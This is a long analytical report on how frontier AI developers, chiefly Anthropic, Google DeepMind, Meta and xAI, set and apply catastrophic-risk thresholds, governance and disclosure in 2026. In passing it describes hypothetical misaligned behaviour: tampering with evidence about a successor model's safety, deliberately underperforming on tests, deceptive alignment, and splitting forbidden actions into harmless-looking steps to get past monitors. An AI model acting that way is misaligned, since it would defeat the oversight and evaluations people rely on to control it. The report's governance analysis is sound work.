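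- **Misaligned models in high-stakes settings.** People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model that helps to train its successor might tamper with the evidence about whether that successor is safe.
- **Automated research.** A model can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

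Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for hacking, although a model's hacking ability led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra. Anthropic's risk reports must cover the four dangers above and may cover others. The policy does set a threshold for misalignment, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework treated misalignment mainly as something to guard against once a model was dangerous for another reason.

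### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

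Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it now lists security strong enough to withstand most attacks by well-resourced states as a recommendation to the industry.

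The policy still requires some delays for "highly capable" models, but these requirements depend on competitors. Anthropic defines such models as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
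- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their protections, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay anything.

These duties apply when Anthropic is clearly winning the race or when everyone in it is careful. They don't apply in a close race against somebody careless, which is the case that worries most people and the one Anthropic used to justify the change. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence is clear enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

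The argument about careless rivals is reasonable for one company, but every other company can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a slower pace. Anthropic proposes outside enforcement, ideally by third parties with authority over all the leading developers. Until that exists, the policy offers less protection against a race than the previous version did on paper.

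The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. He gave the company credit for saying so openly when it could have changed the rule quietly just before a release. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and had added a regular risk report and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself.

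The timing still looks awkward. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, changing its rules as its models came close to triggering them, as OpenAI had in August.

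The later revisions were smaller. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This provision permits a pause but does not require one. Version 3.2 gave the company's trust new powers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 changed the AI-research threshold and reduced the required audience for unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

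### Who applies the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of putting the policy into practice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. The officer interprets the policy, makes sure it has enough resources, checks major contracts against it, handles reports of violations, and approves decisions to develop or release models based on the risk assessments.

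The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have a role. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of the board.

| Who | What they may decide |
|---|---|
| Chief executive (Dario Amodei) and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead; what policy changes to propose |
| Board | Whether to adopt policy changes, after consulting the trust |
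| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whether a risk report needs outside review; whether to accept the reviewers Anthropic has chosen |
| Board and trust together | Whether to approve a risk report that relies heavily on "marginal risk" |

A marginal-risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. This is an easy excuse for a company racing its competitors, so it makes sense that a risk report relying on it needs approval from people who don't run the company. For any other risk report, the chief executive and the officer decide, then inform the board and the trust.

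On paper, the officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Employees who suspect a violation can report it anonymously, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member.

The policy is much vaguer about the staff below this level. It leaves the assessments to "internal subject matter experts" and doesn't name their teams or managers. In practice, several groups share the work:

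- **Testing for dangerous capabilities.** This is the job of the Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham led in 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic placed it in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, another co-founder, so it does not sit with the researchers who train Claude. A separate "AI R&D Intel team" seems to follow how good the models are at AI research. METR (2026), the outside evaluator, interviewed one of its members before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1.
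- **Building safeguards.** Safeguards staff work on the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, on access rules for trusted users, and on finding ways around their own defences. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with what outside participants had found in its bug bounties, which pay people for discovering weaknesses. It declared this goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.
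- **Alignment research.** Alignment researchers study how Claude tends to behave, including by examining its internal workings, and test whether their own audits would catch a model with bad intentions. Jan Leike joined Anthropic to do this kind of research after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

Anthropic therefore divides among several teams the work that Seed has put in one department, then brings it together in the risk report and the Responsible Scaling Officer's review. The policy does not set out the reporting lines between those teams and the officer, so it is hard to tell how easily a manager with a launch date could pressure a tester.

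### How Anthropic defines AI-accelerated research

The threshold for automated research is the best test of this system because Anthropic had to decide in 2026 whether its models had crossed it. AI that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone can prepare for them.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. In the other, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two things:

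- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

"Double" means two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both its computing and the efficiency of its methods, which together have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing. Two normal years would give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company moving at double speed would gain a factor of 81 in one year, not 18.

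Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the training run, and many of the extra experiments will fail.

Version 3.4 also settled how to treat a case in which progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to its old speed. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic argues that the two effects might keep cancelling out, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the point where AI improvement becomes self-reinforcing. This reading makes the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it five weeks before publishing a report on whether the company had met the threshold. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

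### The August risk report

Anthropic published that report on 14 August. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models now scored too high on its best tests for those tests to measure improvement.

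Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

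METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, and criticized Anthropic for understating the acceleration. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about the previous risk report, from February. It found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

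The August report still compares well with what most companies publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed several alarming things it could have kept private. The classifier gap is a good example. But Anthropic gave the public a clear "no" on the most important threshold, while the private document was closer to "probably not, but we can't be sure".

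### METR's estimate of the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

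Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted trends to the index before and after October 2025 and compared their slopes, but the result depends heavily on how one fits and compares the trends.

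| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | About 1.9 times (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The interval in the main analysis reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't show that Anthropic had reached a factor of two. METR's overall judgement also drew on non-public evidence. A rather slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

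METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher considered hiring the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If that is roughly right, most of the time they save does not lead to better models, or at least not yet.

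METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with answers that a computer can grade. An AI that speeds up progress on those tasks may help much less with deciding which research is worth doing, so AP (2026) summarised the finding too broadly when it described Anthropic as developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers accelerate. This reason is plausible, since Anthropic shouldn't give a careless rival a recipe for faster AI research, but it is also very convenient commercially. McCandlish said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

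### What followed from meeting the threshold

Anthropic warned in a first amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it stated that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both amendments and notes that Anthropic based its decision on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

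Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow for this. It is right to base an early warning on a forecast, since the warning is of little use once the acceleration has happened.

For a company that meets this threshold, Anthropic's plan is to:

- finish ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April;
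- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models;
- assess systematically how its models behave, and test whether its own audits work;
- get better at attacking its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounties, which it says it achieved in October;
- publish its progress on all of this in risk reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

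This list does not include a pause. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a threshold without the required protections. The current policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and neither seems to apply. OpenAI is either ahead or too close behind for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a long lead, and it would be hard to show that every competitor has its risks under control.

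The policy's wording also leaves a gap, because it requires a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has decided that the company has met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 has not, so the strictest form of this requirement may not apply until the next model. Anthropic must publish another risk report by mid-February 2027, and how it handles this question will show how much the November decision changed.

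OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold, at five times the earlier pace of progress instead of double, but reaching it requires the company to halt development.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy permitted this pause but did not require it. The pause addresses only part of the danger from automated research, which comes mainly from models that a company uses internally to build their successors, because it does not restrict internal use.

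In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would apply at the right point and would also cover competitors. In the meantime, Anthropic has taken what Amodei called first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily.

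### Departures and appointments

The record shows much less change among Anthropic's safety staff in 2026 than among OpenAI's. It includes no equivalent at Anthropic of OpenAI's merger of safety and research, or of the dispute over whether an OpenAI team still exists.

Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February to lead preparedness. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned the same month. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule.

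The most important post, Responsible Scaling Officer, has also changed hands. Jared Kaplan took the job in October 2024, but McCandlish held it by November 2026. The policy's changelog doesn't mention the handover, though it lists even typographical corrections. Both men are co-founders with long experience of the policy, so the change probably mattered less than Scandinaro's removal at OpenAI.

The contrast may partly reflect what becomes public. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's reorganisation largely through leaks to Wired and the Financial Times. Anthropic's policy names no teams, so a similar reorganisation below the Responsible Scaling Officer would not require a change to the policy.

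## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have written rules for testing their models for severe dangers, and they publish reports on that testing. They differ more in what outsiders can learn about the people who do the work. Google DeepMind's current rules are 20 pages long and name nobody. Meta's reports name a preparedness team, while most of what the public knows about xAI's safety staff comes from people who have left.

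### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It announced the main change in a short addition to a September 2025 blog post (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, pointed out that each earlier version had come with a press release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four kinds of danger: CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment. For each, the company defines at least one critical capability level, the smallest set of abilities that a model without added protections would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes the company can foresee. The April version added a lower tier, the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant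 but not severe.

| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | No set level |
| CBRN, critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber, critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
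| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its surroundings and can get past basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | No set level |
| AI research acceleration, critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
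| AI research automation, critical | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, and describe how well a company protects a model's weights. Google DeepMind added the "2+" level, which consists of RAND's second level plus defences against dishonest employees and well-resourced non-state attackers.

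These thresholds are vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe". "Expected harm" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That adds ten expected deaths a year. The attack would be severe, but the expected increase in deaths is small, and it's unclear from the framework which of the two matters.

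Google DeepMind sets its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world that has no generative AI, so a model can cross one even if a rival's model already gives as much help. This is the cautious choice, though Google DeepMind does consider rivals' models when it decides on a release.

### Manipulation and misalignment

Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's rules include a full critical level for manipulation. The company calls the level exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". Dangerous manipulation is hard to separate from advertising, campaigning and ordinary advice. A chatbot that talked one user into buying a different phone would fall well short of the threshold, but one that changed how a large share of its users voted, or whether they took a medicine in an epidemic, might reach it. Google DeepMind recommends no more than level 2+ security for a model that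 reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society would have ways to defend itself.

Google DeepMind has changed how its Frontier Safety Framework treats misalignment more than once. The February 2025 version had critical capability levels for "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Misalignment later became an exploratory category. In April 2026 the company merged that category with the one for automated AI research, and the only threshold specifically about misalignment is now the tracked one for stealth and situational awareness.

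To reach that threshold, a model must be able to find and use relevant facts about where it is running, such as whether anyone is logging its commands. It must also be able to get around basic oversight, perhaps by splitting a forbidden action into steps that each look harmless to a monitor. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk, considering how the model tends to behave, what it can do, and how good the company's defences are. If the risk from internal use is too high, it adds protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

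It seems odd to place a possible loss of human control in the tier for harm that is less than severe. As a result, Google DeepMind doesn't have to write the safety case it requires at critical levels. But it presents the threshold as a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and light precautions that start early may be better than strict ones that start late. The phrase "cannot rule out" also makes the threshold easier to reach. OpenAI used the same words about Astra in August.

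### Who approves a Gemini model

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against all of these levels before its first external release. It relies mainly on tests built around particular threats, which it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level so that a model doesn't pass the critical level unnoticed between assessments. For example, if models gain about ten points on a test between assessments, the threshold has to be at least ten points below the critical level.

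Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if they have become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier judgement of their risk. This rule affects many releases. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind usually decides whether such an update is significant after each new round of post-training, using the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. The company compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, which should catch a series of small updates that add up to a large one.

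If a model has reached a tracked or critical level, staff develop safeguards, test how easily an attacker could get round them, and estimate the remaining risk. Before the model goes to anyone outside Google, "the appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable. For the levels on AI research and misalignment, Google also requires this approval before high-risk internal uses, such as building its security systems or automating AI research.

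On paper this gives the governance function the power to stop a release, but Google DeepMind doesn't say who that function is. The current framework names no council, committee or executive, and its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The function could be a panel of safety specialists or a manager with a financial stake in the launch. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

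The framework doesn't name a head of preparedness or describe a reporting line either. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed Google's public safety statement for its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Both are presumably senior in this work, but that doesn't mean either has veto power.

The conditions for approval also leave Google DeepMind a lot of room.

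- **Further development.** Safeguards against misuse are a condition only for release outside Google. For a model to stay in development, its weights must have adequate security. A failure there could in principle stop the work, and METR listed Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. But the company can count security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.
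- **Rivals' models.** If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have extra requirements for using this kind of argument. For Google DeepMind it is one consideration among several, and the framework attaches no special procedure to it.
- **Small releases.** The company may skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

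Google DeepMind explains some of this by arguing that certain protections do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them. It also says it wants to balance safety with innovation. The first argument is strongest for the theft of weights, since a thief will target whichever company guards its models worst. It is weaker for a model that might misbehave inside Google, where protection depends mostly on Google's own precautions, whatever other developers do.

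Google DeepMind promises little to outsiders in its framework. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments.

### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later Dragan and Popa published their statement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is the fullest account of how Google applied its framework.

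Google assessed Argon against the critical levels for all three kinds of misuse, and against the new tracked level for CBRN. It also considered whether Argon might detect a CBRN test and deliberately do badly on it. Outside organisations tested the model in each of the three areas. Google gave about eleven pages to the critical level for manipulation, compared with five for CBRN and two for hacking, even though the manipulation level is exploratory. This suggests that Google takes manipulation seriously, although length is a poor measure of rigour.

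Google's protections for Argon are less even across types of misuse. Google measured how well its safeguards covered hacking and CBRN, and how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden help. The report's section on misuse safeguards includes no such measurements for manipulation. This may be because manipulation is so hard to block, since a request for a persuasive message, unlike one for a pathogen recipe, usually doesn't look suspicious by itself. Google also has a trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, and monitors accounts after launch.

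Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and said that people remained involved in the work, although some parts were becoming automated. Based on these findings, Argon was below both critical levels for AI research.

Google DeepMind allows itself to use records of its own progress, as well as tests of the model, to answer this question. For weapons, it has to assume that an outsider may try harder than its testers did to draw out a dangerous ability, but it doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than Google to speed up AI research. That seems right, and using the records also helps with the problem Anthropic had in August, when its tests became too easy for its models. The disadvantage is that the records are private.

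Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that a model has already made progress substantially faster, and the framework doesn't define "substantially". Any early warning has to come from the alert threshold. Anthropic met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research in November based on a forecast, so the same company could meet one lab's threshold but not the other's.

Google also examined Argon's alignment, looking for specification gaming (satisfying the literal wording of a task in a way nobody wanted), cheating and overreach. A separate part of the report covers AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in case its alignment has failed. Seed wants its department to do similar work for agents, but has so far presented this as a research plan, whereas Google presents evidence about one model.

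### Meta's new framework

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 grew out of commitments the company signed with other developers in May 2024. It covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers from forthcoming models at least as capable as the best then available. On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced it with a version that the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called "significantly updated and more rigorous".

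The clearest difference is in the dangers covered. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* keeps the two earlier subjects, which were mostly about people misusing a model, and adds loss of control. Meta now also has to consider whether a model might cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. The addition looks well timed after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Meta's list leaves out manipulation and nuclear and radiological weapons, though Meta describes the three areas as its current focus and says it is preparing for AI's capabilities in other areas too.

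Meta grades a model both before and after it adds safeguards, as OpenAI did in 2023. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, shows how this works:

1. Without safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold, apparently for both hacking and chemical and biological dangers.
2. For loss of control it was already at "moderate or lower".
3. Meta added several layers of safeguards, tested them, and concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" everywhere.
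4. It released the model.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the third step. It is hard to test whether a model can help with an attack, and harder to show that layers of safeguards will stop people who have months to look for a gap, as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers showed. A company that wants to launch will also find it much easier to add one more safeguard than to accept a grade of "high".

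The grade after safeguards also depends on how people access the model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on the first model in the series, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant. Meta can monitor requests and close accounts on that service. The same conclusion would not justify releasing the weights, because people could then run the model outside Meta's control.

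Meta tested the model again when it added a mode in which several agents work on one problem. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that this mode stayed within the same risk thresholds as the original. Retesting was worthwhile because more agents and longer reasoning can make a system more capable without any change to the weights, and a company that tests only newly trained models may miss that gain.

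### Who applies the rules at Meta

Meta has a preparedness team. The Muse Spark 1.1 report lists its authors as the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team. MSL stands for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Meta created in 2025 when it reorganised its AI work. Red teaming means attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses.

Meta's team is the closest match to Seed's new department among the five Western companies, at least in name. Both companies put alignment and preparedness in one team, inside the organisation that develops the models. Unlike Seed's, Meta's team has a published record of applying written thresholds to a model before release.

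Meta discloses much less about authority in these reports. Nathaniel Li is the contact for the July report, but a contact need not be the head of the team, and the team's name doesn't show whom its head reports to. Meta described its first Muse Spark report as containing the evidence that "informed our launch decision", so the tests came before the decision and had some part in it. The July report goes directly from stating that the risks were acceptable to stating that "we therefore release" the model, as if no separate decision were needed. This matters little when the tests go well, but if the team had found the safeguards inadequate and a senior executive had disagreed, an outsider couldn't tell from these documents who would have prevailed.

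METR also counted Meta's earlier framework among those that set conditions for halting development.

### xAI's framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In December 2025 METR's comparison included its Risk Management Framework. By the following April the company was using the title "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" for a document it dated to 2025, probably a later version of the same rules.

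xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, divides the company's tests into two groups. One measures how the model behaves, under the headings of malicious use and loss of control. The other applies the framework to what the model is capable of in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Testers need both results to know how much depends on the model's refusals.

xAI's list of dangers is therefore about as wide as Google DeepMind's and wider than Meta's. Its written commitments looked weaker in METR's comparison. METR credited xAI with provisions on accountability and on updating its policy. It did not include xAI among the companies that:

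- stated conditions for halting development;
- committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests;
- specified how often they would test.

Google DeepMind and Meta were on all three lists. xAI's second omission may be the most serious in practice, because a test run with too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe, and then no rule about halting would apply. METR compared the texts as they stood in December, so xAI may have filled some of these gaps since.

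### Departures from xAI

xAI lost both of its best-known safety leaders within a week in February 2026. One was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. The other was Norman Mu, who had led a safety team for post-training and reasoning. In a farewell post on X, Mu listed the company's first Risk Management Framework and first model cards among the team's milestones. xAI therefore lost the person who had overseen its safety work and the person who had led the team behind its main safety document.

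Ba was responsible for both research and safety, as Wu Yonghui was at Seed before December and Mark Chen is at OpenAI. It is unclear who took over Ba's safety duties, or whether anyone replaced Mu.

The departures were part of a much larger exodus. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported that at least 11 engineers and two co-founders announced they were leaving in the week after news of the SpaceX deal. By then half of the founding team had gone. Some said they were leaving to start something new. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted that Ba and Tony Wu, the other departing co-founder, both spoke warmly of the company. It also suggested that more founders might leave to cash in their stock options. So the exits alone are weak evidence of a dispute about safety.

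Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher account, which Ha summarised. One called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and the other said Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged". Both spoke anonymously, and at least one had left before the February departures, so they may not have known the latest state of the team. Neither gave a headcount, which would be more useful than "dead org", since employees could describe a team of any size that way if nobody took their advice.

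Musk said the departures were part of an effort to organise xAI more effectively. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that in March, when another co-founder left, Musk wrote that xAI was being rebuilt "from the foundations up" because it had not been built correctly the first time. In these statements he was describing the whole company, and he did not say whether it still had a working safety team.

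The Grok 4.20 report is the best evidence in xAI's favor. xAI published it about eight weeks after Ba and Mu left, so somebody there was still testing models for CBRN, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. This doesn't refute the former employees. The researchers who built Grok could run existing tests without a dedicated safety team, and a company can publish results that didn't influence the launch.

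A lawsuit may produce better evidence about that influence. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was not prioritizing safety in developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are one side's allegations in a California state court. If the case leads xAI to hand over internal messages, they could show what happened when an employee tried to raise a safety problem with the people who decide on releases.

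## What laws and independent tests let outsiders check

A lawsuit like Devin Kim's is a slow way to find out what happens inside an AI company. Several laws now require the largest developers to disclose some of this information routinely, and OpenAI has begun letting a few outside researchers look for themselves. The main legal rules differ in which companies they cover.

| Rule | In force | Whom it covers | Notable duty |
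|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |
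| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents |
| China's generative AI measures | Since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in China | Keep out banned content; some services need a security assessment |

### California's disclosure law

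The text of Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations, along with the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and must:

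- publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
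- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Breaking a published promise is therefore a legal risk as well as a public-relations one, but the company still decides what to promise. The law requires it to describe its thresholds, its internal governance and its use of third parties. It doesn't set a threshold or require that outsiders test the model or that anyone have the power to stop a release. In the document it uses to comply, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

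The public also sees less than the state does, because incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined incident data. A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

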